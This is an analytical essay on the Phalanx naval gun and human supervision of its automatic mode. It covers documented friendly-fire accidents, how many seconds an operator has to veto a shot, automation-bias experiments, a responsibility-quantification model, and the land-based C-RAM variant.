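Naval Gazing counts only two times that a Phalanx at sea has shot down something other than a test or training target. One was a missile that USS Gravely destroyed in 2024, and the other was an American A-6 Intruder with two men aboard.

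On 4 June 1996 the jet was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during RIMPAC, a multinational exercise in the Pacific. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, it was flying at 340 knots and 700 feet in clear weather. The crew of the destroyer had to identify the jet, then find the target behind it and fire at that. The target was only about six feet long, but carried radar-reflecting material to make it easier to find. The gun's radar locked onto the jet instead, and the burst set the jet's engines on fire. Both men ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

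Japanese defence officials at first said that the gun's programming should have made it unable to hit the plane, and that something had gone wrong, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). In October the Japanese inquiry blamed human error, concluding that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone contacted the jet to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The inquiry also faulted the captain for failing to notice the mistake.

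How bad the mistake was depends on the length of the tow cable, which is in dispute. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese official gave the length as 100 metres. At 340 knots, a target on the longer cable would pass any given point more than 20 seconds after the jet. On the shorter cable it would pass just over half a second later, enough time for the gun to fire nearly 30 rounds. The inquiry's finding makes more sense with the longer cable, because an officer with 20 seconds could have waited, whereas with the shorter one the exercise itself would have been reckless.

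The accident is poor evidence against automatic fire, since an officer gave the order. National Security Journal says the gun was under manual control, which would fit the inquiry's finding, but it is not a strong source for such a detail. The machine may not have malfunctioned. A jet approaching at 340 knots fits the profile under many plausible speed limits, and the program could not identify it as the wrong target.

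The officer knew that a crewed jet was in front of the target. He had good weather, no real missile to deal with and a pilot he could have contacted. Human approval protects people only if the human adds something the program lacks, and here the officer did not. The accident also does not support the claim that the guns only shoot at objects, because the gun's radar locked onto an aircraft with two men in it when a decoy built for easy detection was nearby. A camera like the one on Block 1B would probably have helped, because it lets an operator see what the gun is pointing at.

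### Where campaigners draw the line

In 2023 Verity Coyle of Amnesty International gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in London on artificial intelligence in weapon systems. Asked whether a ban should cover existing defences such as the Royal Navy's Phalanx, she answered, "If it is targeting humans, yes." UK Defence Journal, which reported the exchange, took her to mean that states should ban any system that targets humans.

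Her answer leaves open what counts as targeting humans. If it means that the weapon is programmed to find people, Phalanx in automatic mode does not do it, because a person on a deck or in the water moves far too slowly to fit the profile. Stray rounds have hit other ships, but hitting people by accident is not targeting them. If it means firing at things with people inside, the ban would cover automatic mode whenever the gun might engage a crewed jet. The Red Cross proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people needs the same clarification. Docherty's remark that Phalanx targets munitions suggests that at least some campaigners have missiles in mind and have not said what they think about jets.

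A defender can reply that the crew of an attacking warplane are among the clearest lawful targets in war, because they belong to an enemy force and are taking part in an attack. Crootof's point that one can presume such a pilot is fit to fight removes most of the difficulty about the wounded. The law protects aircrew who bail out of a stricken aircraft, but someone under a parachute moves far too slowly to match the target profile.

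The reply shows that killing the pilot can be lawful. Coyle's objection is partly about who decides, since she told the committee that autonomous weapons threaten human dignity as well as the right to life. Someone who shares her view may think that a program should not select a person to be killed even when the killing is lawful. But this objection seems weaker here than for a weapon that seeks out individuals. In manual mode against a fast jet, the sailor who approves the shot may have no more information about the pilot than the program has, since he sees a contact closing at 480 knots and a recommendation to fire.

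The more serious weakness in the defender's reply is that it covers only enemy aircraft, and the profile does not distinguish them from other aircraft. Outside a major war, most crewed aircraft that come near a warship are probably friendly or neutral. Someone has to identify them before the gun fires, so in automatic mode the claim that the gun fires only at objects depends on what the captain knows about nearby aircraft.

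A navy at war with an enemy that flies crewed jets can't make that claim. It must either use manual mode and respond more slowly to missiles, or accept that the program will sometimes select an aircraft with a pilot in it. Navies seem to have accepted the second option when they bought the gun, since its primary mission includes "high speed aircraft".

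## Can a supervisor step in before the gun fires?

The gun's program cannot tell a friendly jet from a missile, so the supervisor is the last person who can catch the mistake. Docherty accepts Phalanx partly because a person can override it, and the American exemption requires a supervising operator. Whether automatic mode belongs at level 4 or level 5 on Sharkey's scale also depends on whether the operator can use the veto. All three rely on a sailor at a panel being able to notice a wrong target and stop the gun in time. The published ranges are good enough to check roughly whether that is possible.

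### How many seconds there are

The supervisor can step in from when the search radar picks up a contact until the gun opens fire. In the table, the search radar detects the contact at 10 nautical miles, the tracking radar takes over at 4.5, and the gun fires at 1. After the tracking radar takes over, the gun swings towards the contact, which is the clearest sign of which target the system has selected. The jet, helicopter and drone fly at the same speeds as in the earlier example about speed limits.

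| Contact | Detection to firing | Hand-over to firing | Last nautical mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic missile, 700 m/s | 24 seconds | 9 seconds | Under 3 seconds |
| Subsonic missile, 300 m/s | 56 seconds | 22 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Jet, 480 knots | 68 seconds | 26 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Helicopter, 130 knots | About 4 minutes | 97 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Drone, 100 knots | Over 5 minutes | About 2 minutes | 36 seconds |

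Published ranges differ, but the differences change these times only slightly. NavWeaps puts the hand-over at 5 miles and opening fire at 2, so the two missiles would cover the distance between them in about 8 and 19 seconds instead of 9 and 22. The detection range is less certain, because a radar may pick up a small or very low object later than a large one. A helicopter that takes off from a neighbouring ship may first appear well inside 4.5 miles.

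A supervisor who overrides the gun after it opens fire is too late to protect a crewed aircraft. The first round takes about 1.6 seconds to reach a helicopter one mile away, and by then the gun has fired nearly 120 rounds.

Supervisors have the least time to stop fire on the fastest targets, which are also the least likely to be friendly. Hardly any friendly aircraft would fly at a warship at 700 metres a second just above the waves, so anything that does is almost certainly a missile. Having only nine seconds is therefore a serious problem in manual mode, where someone must approve the shot, but a smaller one where the supervisor only has to veto it. A helicopter leaves the supervisor over a minute and a half, even after the hand-over. A jet is the hard case because it moves like a subsonic missile and leaves 26 seconds.

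Bode and Watts doubted that anyone could deliberate in about six seconds, a figure that comes from the machines' response times. Against a missile at twice the speed of sound, Goalkeeper reportedly needs 5.5 seconds from detection to kill, opening fire at 1,500 metres and destroying the missile at 300. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in under two seconds, which leaves less than four seconds between detection and the first shot. This means the missile would have been only about 4 kilometres away at detection, although Goalkeeper's search radar can reach much further. The 5.5 seconds therefore reflects how fast the gun can react to a missile detected late, and a supervisor often, though not always, has longer.

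### What a person can do with half a minute

A supervisor must notice that the gun has selected a contact, suspect that the selection is wrong and find out what the contact is before pressing the override. Pressing it takes hardly any time, since someone waiting for a light to come on can press a button about a quarter of a second after it does. Published measurements of how long gun crews need for the earlier steps are hard to find.

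The frigate USS Stark's encounter with an Iraqi jet in 1987 gives some idea of how long the last step can take. The crew tried to identify the jet by radio, and 37 seconds passed between the first warning and the second (Los Angeles Times, 1987). A crew in more of a hurry could surely have repeated the call sooner. But one attempt to reach a pilot, with a pause for the reply, could easily use up the 26 seconds that a fast jet leaves after the hand-over.

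If a supervisor already knows that two friendly jets are due from the north-east, five or ten seconds may be enough to see why the gun has swung that way and press a button to stop it. A supervisor who has to look up the flight schedule, ask a colleague or call the aircraft may not manage it in 26 seconds. The veto is therefore usable mainly by supervisors who found out what friendly aircraft to expect before the contact appeared.

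### Experiments on people who check a machine

People with enough time to step in may still use it badly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had 10 or 7 seconds per picture, about as long as a supervisor has after the hand-over when the missile is supersonic. After each answer, most received advice, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could then change their answer.

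Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the cases where they received advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people trust a machine too readily.

Participants could barely do the task, however. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they got an average of 2.65 pictures right, when guessing would have given 2.5. They therefore had good reason to change their answers after hearing advice they believed was competent. The findings apply more to supervisors who cannot judge a contact for themselves than to those who can.

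Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the other group.

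The cadets were also harder to mislead. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. These rates are low partly because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. A separate analysis covered only wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, cadets followed an estimated 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations, or about one in twelve, and the comparison group followed 18.2 per cent.

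Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the public did. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that soldiers simply do what a computer tells them.

Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, with almost no difference between cadets and the public. Some of these participants may have been confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a real example of rejecting correct output, writing that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Their account is more favourable to Aegis than that of Bode and Watts, who put part of the blame on the system.

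A supervisor can also wrongly stop the gun from firing at a real threat. Suppose that during a heavy missile attack the gun picks 1,000 targets, of which 999 are missiles and one is a friendly jet. A supervisor who always spots the jet, but also wrongly stops one engagement in a hundred, saves one aircraft and lets about ten missiles through. With no missiles about, the same supervisor would do no harm. So how much a supervisor should distrust the gun depends on how likely an attack is, and the crew needs to agree on this beforehand.

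### How far the experiments resemble an operations room

A ship's supervisor has some advantages over these participants, though not every difference favours the supervisor. The supervisor has training, colleagues on a headset and information that the gun lacks, while each participant had a partly hidden picture and a guide. In this respect, the experiments probably understate how well a good crew would perform.

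In other respects the results may overstate how well a supervisor would do. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which forced them to think about the picture. In automatic mode the gun selects a target first, and the supervisor may never form a separate opinion. The participants also had only one thing to do at a time, and the cadets finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, whereas a sailor at the gun's panel has the long, uneventful watch that Hawley thought unreasonable.

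Kahn and colleagues' experiments also could not measure errors of omission, which matter most in automatic mode, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. Psychologists define these as failures to act because no machine prompted the person, and they call following a machine's bad advice an error of commission. Approving a bad recommendation in manual mode is an error of commission, but letting the gun fire at a friendly jet in automatic mode is closer to an error of omission, since the supervisor only has to do nothing.

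Reliability may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. About half the advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong, so those experiments may understate how much a crew trusts a gun with no record of errors.

The experiments are therefore decent evidence that people with little time make mistakes in both directions, and that some groups make fewer than others. They can't show how often a Phalanx supervisor would make mistakes. A navy could measure that fairly cheaply by adding false targets to routine drills without telling the crew which targets were false.

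### A measure of the human share

One can also ask how much difference supervisors make, rather than how often they err. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a formula for this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* and apply it to a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself. By responsibility they mean the person's actual causal contribution to what happens, not blame or legal liability.

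For a ship gun, let *Y* be the program's verdict on a contact, threat or no threat, and let *Z* be whether the gun fires. The human share is

*R* = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. For an event with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The denominator is the uncertainty about whether the gun will fire at a contact. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains after the program's verdict is known, which only the human can account for in the model.

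Suppose the radar picks up 100 contacts and the program marks 20 of them as threats. The supervisor vetoes one of the 20 and never adds a target.

1. The gun fires at 19 contacts in 100, so *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of a 19 per cent chance, about 0.70 bits.
2. For the 80 contacts that the program ignores, the outcome is certain and the entropy is 0.
3. For the 20 threats, the chance of a veto is 5 per cent, which has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. These are a fifth of all contacts, so *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is about 0.06 bits.
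4. Dividing 0.06 by 0.70 gives a human share of about 8 per cent.

On this measure, a supervisor who never vetoes anything has no share of causal responsibility, because the program's verdict settles every case. With one veto per 1,000 threats, the share is about 0.3 per cent. A supervisor who almost never overrides the program has almost no causal responsibility, regardless of who is in charge under the navy's rules.

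Douer and Meyer also calculate the share a perfectly rational operator would have, based on how well the human and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. They measure this ability as the gap, in standard deviations, between the average readings for targets and for other objects. When the machine's gap is more than twice the human's, the human share falls below 20 per cent, and when it is more than three times as large, the share is close to zero, because a rational operator would follow a much better machine.

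How much a supervisor adds depends on what the supervisor and the gun are judging. A radar and computer are much better than a sailor at telling a fast, approaching object from a seagull or a wave, so a sailor who double-checks that judgement adds little. But Phalanx cannot tell a friendly jet from an enemy one, and the crew may have IFF replies and a flight schedule to help them do so. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they bring something the machine lacks, such as their own source of information. A supervisor who watches only the gun's own display therefore adds almost nothing, but one who follows the wider air picture may add more.

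*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments that largely supported the model. Participants classified signals with help from machines of different quality, and the predicted shares of responsibility correlated strongly both with what people did and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task but had an excellent machine. They relied on it less than they should have, and so took a larger share than was good for the result. This fits the cadets' habit of rejecting good advice.

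### Why a low share does not settle the question

The formula measures a supervisor's influence, even when that influence is worthless. A supervisor who decided by coin toss whether to engage each of the 20 threats in the example would have a share of about 43 per cent, more than five times that of the supervisor who stopped one wrong engagement. A supervisor who reversed every verdict would have a share of zero, because anyone who knew the verdict could predict the outcome perfectly.

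A good supervisor can also have a low share. If the gun picks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, a supervisor who catches every mistake has a share of about 0.3 per cent, and one who is asleep has a share of zero. That difference is tiny, even though the first supervisor could save a helicopter crew that the second would not. The measure is therefore more useful for exposing empty claims that "a human is in charge" than for deciding whether supervision is worth having.

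Defenders of the guns would add that the formula starts counting too late, because it counts the effects of the captain's choice of mode and the crew's speed limits as the machine's. That is a fair complaint if the question is total human control, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on the supervisor in particular, as the American exemption does.

The model also gives the same share to an operator who must approve each shot and one who can only veto it, because either can decide whether the gun fires. Douer and Meyer get this result because their model leaves out time, as they acknowledge. Manual and automatic mode may indeed differ less than their labels suggest when there is enough time, but they have opposite results when time runs out. The captain's choice of mode therefore determines who is at risk if the operator is too slow. The gun won't fire in manual mode, which endangers the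 ship, but it will fire in automatic mode, which endangers any friendly aircraft in the way.

### Stark and Gravely

An Iraqi jet's attack on the USS Stark in May 1987 killed 37 sailors and wounded 21, according to *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019). The Los Angeles Times reported that the crew began tracking the jet at 70 nautical miles and saw at 27 miles that it had turned on its radar. They took the signal for an ordinary search. They sent the first radio warning about three minutes later, when the jet was some 12 miles away.

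A U.S. Naval Institute account describes what went wrong in the operations room in the last few minutes. When an officer noticed that the jet had changed course, someone called the captain, Glenn Brindel, but could not find him. The pilot was firing his second missile as the ship radioed to ask who he was. The crew did not put Phalanx into standby until then, and in standby it could not fire by itself. A lookout reported an incoming missile to the operations room, but nobody told the officer directing the defence.

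If both accounts are right, the second missile left the jet about 12 miles out. At an Exocet's speed of around 600 miles an hour, it needed about 80 seconds to reach the ship. That seems enough time for a ready crew to switch a gun to automatic mode. The Navy's inquiry also found that time was not the main problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that the inquiry blamed serious command deficiencies and concluded that the ship's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended her without her taking the first hit.

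The Stark case better illustrates the danger of an unprepared crew than the danger of keeping people in the loop, for which it is often cited. A gun in standby is not in use, so it isn't under closer human control than a gun in automatic mode. Automatic mode would have had the real advantage of not needing three or four people to pass a message along in a minute. It might still not have saved the ship, because Phalanx also needs a clear line of fire past the ship's own structure. It would also have endangered harmless aircraft, which Brindel wanted to avoid.

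In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its automatic gun to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile. If the missile was flying at 300 metres a second, it was at most about six seconds from the ship. A destroyer like Gravely carries several weapons that can hit a missile much further out. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, asked a senior defence official why the crew had needed the gun, and the official declined to say.

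The Navy does not seem to have said publicly which mode Gravely's Phalanx was in. The distance of a mile does not indicate the mode, because Phalanx opens fire at about that range in any mode. Houthi forces had been firing at ships in the area for months, so an alert operator could perhaps have approved the shot during the 22 seconds after the hand-over, but automatic mode is at least as likely. The Gravely incident shows that a last-ditch gun can save a ship, but until the Navy says more, it is not evidence that the gun had to fire without a human decision.

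### The argument from necessity

Many people who defend automatic mode think the crew has no choice but to use it, and don't really believe that the supervisor controls it. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article, presents these systems as responding automatically, faster than humans can react. If a crew may defend itself, and automatic mode is the only way to do so, then the crew may use it.

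This argument is strong for fast missiles because waiting for approval takes up much of the time available to shoot. Goalkeeper reportedly fires at missiles between 1,500 and 300 metres away, and a missile at 700 metres a second crosses that stretch in 1.7 seconds. If the gun recommends firing at 1,500 metres and the operator takes one second to approve, well over half the shooting time is gone. Two seconds would use up all of it. At 300 metres a second, the missile takes four seconds to cross the same stretch, so a one-second approval uses a quarter of the shooting time. The ship might survive that delay, but the crew gains little from it, because nobody can learn anything new about the contact in one second.

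An operator could approve firing earlier, while the gun is still tracking. This could work well against a single subsonic missile if the ship has a good air picture and the operator expects the missile, but it would soon fail against several missiles at once. The claim that a human cannot decide on each shot therefore seems right for supersonic missiles and mass attacks.

Necessity can excuse a lack of control, but it should not be counted as control. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim without consent because waiting could be fatal. The emergency excuses the missing consent, but the patient still has not consented. Similarly, a crew facing a supersonic missile may be right to let the gun fire without a usable veto. A test of human control should then record an exception justified by the emergency, and should not credit the supervisor with decisions that nobody could have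 made.

The distinction matters in practice because an excuse covers only the emergency. It does not cover leaving the gun in automatic mode from habit when nobody expects an attack (how long a crew may reasonably expect one is a question about the activation window). The excuse is also weaker if the navy helped to create the emergency. A ship that detects missiles earlier or shoots them down further away has less need of a gun that fires without a human decision, though outer defences do not stop everything, as the attack on Gravely showed.

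Lack of time is weakest as an excuse for automatic fire when the target is slow. A drone at 100 knots takes about two minutes to fly from 4.5 miles away to 1 mile away, and a boat at 40 knots takes more than five minutes to cover the same distance. A person can look at a camera picture, ask a colleague and still shoot in time. Phalanx's surface mode already works this way.

Trevithick (2026) reports in *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* that at least one US Navy destroyer now carries the Mk 38 Mod 4, a remotely operated mount that combines a 30 mm cannon with a heavy machine gun and is especially useful against drones. This makes it harder to argue that only an automatic gun can deal with a slow drone. It does not prove that the Navy doubts automatic fire, since the Navy may simply want more guns.

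Large numbers of drones could revive the argument. If ten arrive together, one operator has about twelve seconds for each, little more than the participants had for their pictures of aircraft. A second gun with its own operator would double that time. A navy that wants people to decide about slow targets can gain some of the necessary time by adding guns and crew, but an extra operator would not speed up approval against a supersonic missile.

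## Do the place and length of use keep bystanders safe?

If a supervisor often cannot stop a wrong shot in time, the safety of people around the ship depends mostly on where the gun is and how long it stays in automatic mode. Docherty accepts Phalanx partly because its surroundings are relatively controlled. Even Bode and Watts, who find human supervision of air defences seriously inadequate, grant that crews operate them in controlled environments. But the ocean is controlled only to the extent that the ship's command can make it so, and a gun that crews may leave on for days is much less tightly limited than one they switch on for ten minutes.

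### How long automatic mode stays on

Navies do not normally publish how many hours their guns spend in automatic mode. The ship's command orders the mode, but captains have to sleep, so on a long patrol they must sometimes leave the decision to the officer directing the ship's defence. Outsiders know about the practice mainly from a few ships that came under attack.

On USS Stark in 1987, the crew put the ship's Phalanx gun in standby only about a minute before the first missile hit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute account. The battleship USS Missouri did better on 25 February 1991, while shelling the coast of Kuwait. Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm missiles at her shortly before five in the morning, and the crew of an American jet saw the launches, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. One missile soon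 fell into the sea. Missouri's crew switched her four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but the guns did not fire, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the other missile.

This is the easiest practice to defend, because the crew had a known threat and a reason to switch the guns on at that moment. But it depends on early warning. A missile launched 20 nautical miles away and flying at 300 metres a second takes about two minutes to arrive, which is enough time for a ready crew to switch the guns on. If nobody sees the launch, a ship may first detect a sea-skimming missile with less than a minute left. Better warning therefore increases human control, because the captain can leave automatic mode off for longer.

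Even so, Missouri had friendly forces around it when the Iraqis fired. Marine helicopters had just turned back after flying towards the coast to simulate a landing, the jet that reported the launches was in the air, and other warships were close by. Navies tend to send ships into danger in groups, with aircraft overhead, so the gun is most useful where many friendly people are within its range. The case for automatic mode is strongest in an empty ocean, where a ship is less likely to need the gun.

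Bystanders are harder to protect when a ship patrols a threatened strait for days. Suppose a friendly or neutral aircraft comes near every two hours on average, and the crew fails to identify one in a hundred in time.

| Automatic mode stays on for | Expected approaches | Chance of at least one failure to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 0.08 | Under 0.1 per cent |
| Three days | 36 | About 30 per cent |

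Such a failure would not always lead to a shot, because the aircraft must also match the target profile. But a long period of use makes the crew's task harder. Over three days of six-hour watches, twelve teams must each learn which flights are due, and the officer who gave the original order may be asleep when a team makes a mistake.

A captain in the strait could keep the gun in manual mode and order automatic mode only after a warning. This would greatly shorten the activation window, but a missile might arrive without warning. If navies published how many hours their guns had spent in automatic mode, outsiders could better judge how they handle this choice. Navies have good reason to keep current use secret, but an enemy would learn little from a yearly total for a whole fleet, published a few years late.

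### Antrim and El Paso

On 10 February 1983, the frigate USS Antrim was testing weapons off the American east coast when a target drone skipped off the sea and hit her. The Naval History and Heritage Command's official history, *Antrim II (FFG-20)*, records a fire in the wardroom and the electronics spaces and the death of a civilian instructor, but does not mention Phalanx. Other accounts report that the gun had hit the drone at close range and that the wreckage bounced off the water into the ship, but they do not record which mode the gun was in.

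If those accounts are right, the gun hit what it was supposed to hit. The exercise was at fault, because the drone was flying at a ship full of people and its wreckage kept going. Having a sailor approve every shot would not have prevented this, but flying the drone past one side of the ship probably would have. The gun could still have engaged it, because the program also accepts targets that would need to turn to hit the ship.

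The accident on USS El Paso is more relevant to automatic fire. On 11 October 1989, about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia, the cargo ship's Phalanx hit a target drone during an exercise. As the drone fell towards the sea, the gun still treated it as a threat and fired again. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing her navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring a petty officer.

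A second engagement of the same drone suggests automatic mode but doesn't prove it, since an operator in manual mode could have accepted a second recommendation to fire. The Navy at first said only that unidentified objects from the gun had struck the two men. Either way, kill assessment failed. A falling wreck can still be moving towards the ship, and the program apparently did not classify this one as destroyed.

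A supervisor would have had very little time to correct it. If the drone was 100 metres up when the gun hit it, the wreck would have reached the water in about four and a half seconds. Keeping other ships out of the line of fire, for as far as the rounds could travel, was the more reliable safeguard. Failing that, the crew could have blocked the gun from firing towards Iwo Jima.

### Jarrett and Missouri

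The third accident happened in wartime, on the same day as the Silkworm attack, when the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett hit Missouri. Missouri had fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to decoy missiles. According to GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, a US Defense Department account, Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode, malfunctioned "for some reason" and fired a quick burst at the chaff.

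Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off and left dents, but one went through thin metal and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

The accounts disagree about when this happened. GulfLINK places it during the morning attack. The War Zone says that Jarrett held her fire that morning because the missile was out of range. It places the accident in the afternoon, when HMS Exeter mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a sign of a missile launch and warned the other ships. In that version, there was no missile when Jarrett's gun fired at the decoy. The War Zone's account is more detailed and seems more likely, partly because it names the ships present on each occasion.

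In that version, Jarrett's gun was already in automatic mode when it locked on to the chaff, but The War Zone does not say when the crew had switched that mode on. If they had left it on after the morning attack, the activation window had lasted at least seven hours. If they had switched it on for the false alarm, the window had lasted minutes. In the second case, the short window would not have helped, because the crew would have switched the gun to automatic just when other ships were likely to launch chaff.

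"Malfunction" may be a fair description, since a cloud of chaff drifts with the wind and a sensible minimum target speed should exclude it. But without an explanation of the fault, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether the equipment broke or the radar measured the cloud's speed wrongly. A broken part can be repaired, but every gun of the same type could make the same measurement error with chaff.

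The crew knew that Missouri lay two to three miles away behind the chaff, information the gun lacked. Blocking the gun from firing in her direction would have prevented the harm whatever the cause, as long as the block worked. Missouri is 270 metres long, so at 2.5 nautical miles she takes up little more than 3 degrees of the horizon. A blocked sector of 10 degrees would have covered her with some margin and left the gun free to fire across 97 per cent of the horizon. The crew would have had to move the sector as the ships moved, and in a large group several sectors could leave significant gaps in the defence.

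The accident also shows that the gun's short range protects bystanders less than it seems to. Phalanx is effective to 1,625 yards, but its rounds can travel about 6,000 yards (5.5 km). It can reliably hit a missile within an area of about 7 square kilometres, but a stray round can land anywhere within about 95 square kilometres, so a captain who wants to keep bystanders safe has to consider the larger area. The people in danger on Iwo Jima and Missouri were behind the target, and a perfect target profile would not have protected them, because the program checks only the target and not what lies beyond it.

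### Counting accidents

In May 1994 the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired two rounds by mistake while tied up at Pearl Harbor. Sailors were testing the firing circuit, and an investigation found that nobody had properly carried out the inspections that would have revealed live rounds in the gun. The Navy believes the rounds landed in undeveloped mountains. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri accidentally shot down an American jet during an exercise.

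That makes five well-documented accidents, with two deaths. The makers had built more than 850 of the guns by 2017, so there has been about one accident for every 170 guns, but we can learn almost nothing about automatic mode from that ratio. Three of the five accidents happened in exercises and one during maintenance, and an officer gave the order to fire on Yugiri. Jarrett is the only case where automatic mode is well documented, although El Paso may be another.

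Calculating an incident rate for automatic mode would require knowing how long the guns have spent in it. If 850 guns had each served for 20 years, counting only the Jarrett incident would give a rate of one per 17,000 gun-years of service.

| Average time in automatic mode | Total hours | Implied chance of an accident in three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour a year | 17,000 | About 1 in 240 |
| 100 hours a year | 1.7 million | About 1 in 24,000 |

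Either average is possible, and the answers differ by a factor of 100. Knowing the hours would still leave a good deal of doubt, because one accident is a very small sample. If accidents occur randomly at a constant rate, a record of exactly one is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an expected number between about 0.03 and 5.6. An average over all hours would also combine time in empty ocean with time in crowded straits.

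The list is probably incomplete too. A burst that hits only water leaves no damage to explain, and the US Navy's official statement on Missouri came six and a half months after the war's ground campaign ended. Four of the five accidents involved American ships, and the fifth involved an American aircraft. This is partly because the US Navy owns a large share of the guns, but it also publishes more than most navies. The lack of a similar list for Goalkeeper or the Russian guns is therefore weak evidence that they are safer.

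The accidents show that a destroyed target can still kill, that the gun can shoot at something already falling, and that it can fire at a friendly ship's decoy. They do not prove that automatic mode is too dangerous to use, but they are evidence that a narrow target profile and a short effective range are not enough to keep bystanders safe.

### The same gun on land

C-RAM, the US Army's land-based Phalanx, is a useful comparison because the gun stayed much the same while nearly everything around it changed.

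| | Phalanx on a warship | C-RAM at a base |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Missiles and fast aircraft | Rockets and mortar shells |
| Rounds that miss | Fly on until they fall into the sea or hit something | Explode in the air when their tracer burns out |
| Under the line of fire | Usually water, sometimes other ships | The base, and often houses |
| Friendly aircraft | Present on some days | Often landing at or leaving the base |
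| Who decides on each shot | The program in automatic mode, the operator in manual | The operator, within seconds |

The change of ammunition addresses the danger that Missouri faced. A three-second burst at 4,500 rounds a minute fires 225 rounds, and solid penetrators would land on whatever lies beyond the base. Self-destructing rounds greatly reduce this danger, but fragments still fall, and if one round in a hundred failed to explode, each burst would drop about two live rounds, possibly into a town.

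Navies could in principle use the same ammunition at sea. But an explosive round is less suited than a solid penetrator to piercing a heavy anti-ship missile, so a ship that used it would protect its neighbours better but defend itself somewhat less well. That trade-off would not be worthwhile in open ocean.

Aircraft present a different problem, because a round designed to explode in the air can still hit a helicopter before it explodes. The Army therefore has to coordinate the gun with air traffic. The operator's main job is to confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. A human is useful for this check because the gun's own radar and computer do not use identification friend or foe (IFF). The check works only if the operator has a current picture of the airspace, and Crootof's suspicion that approval can become a rubber stamp applies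 fully to an operator without one.

The targets also make approval somewhat easier. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees takes √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to land at range *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 29 seconds at 4 kilometres, and a shell fired more steeply takes longer to cover the same distance. Detection and tracking take up some of that time, so the operator still has to be quick. But a shell on a ballistic path cannot turn, so a computer can predict where it will land, and nobody needs to shoot at one that will miss the base. A sea-skimming missile may give a ship's crew about as long, but it can manoeuvre until impact.

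C-RAM passes the test for targets more easily than the ship gun, because the mortar shells it shoots at carry no people. It would do much worse on the test for place if the Army had kept the naval ammunition and automatic fire. It protected Kabul airport during the American withdrawal in 2021, with a city around it and transport aircraft taking off. To use the gun in a place like that, the Army needed different rounds, coordination with air traffic and a person to approve each engagement. So even if Phalanx has passed the test at sea for forty years, that doesn't show it would pass anywhere else.

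### Retired guns on merchant ships

A British proposal would put Phalanx in another setting, on merchant ships. *Britain urged to stockpile Phalanx guns for merchant ships* (Allison, 2026) describes a paper by William Freer of the Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank. Freer wants Britain to keep Phalanx guns and decoy launchers as the navy replaces them, and to bolt them onto requisitioned merchant ships in a crisis, because NATO navies have too few warships to escort such ships reliably.

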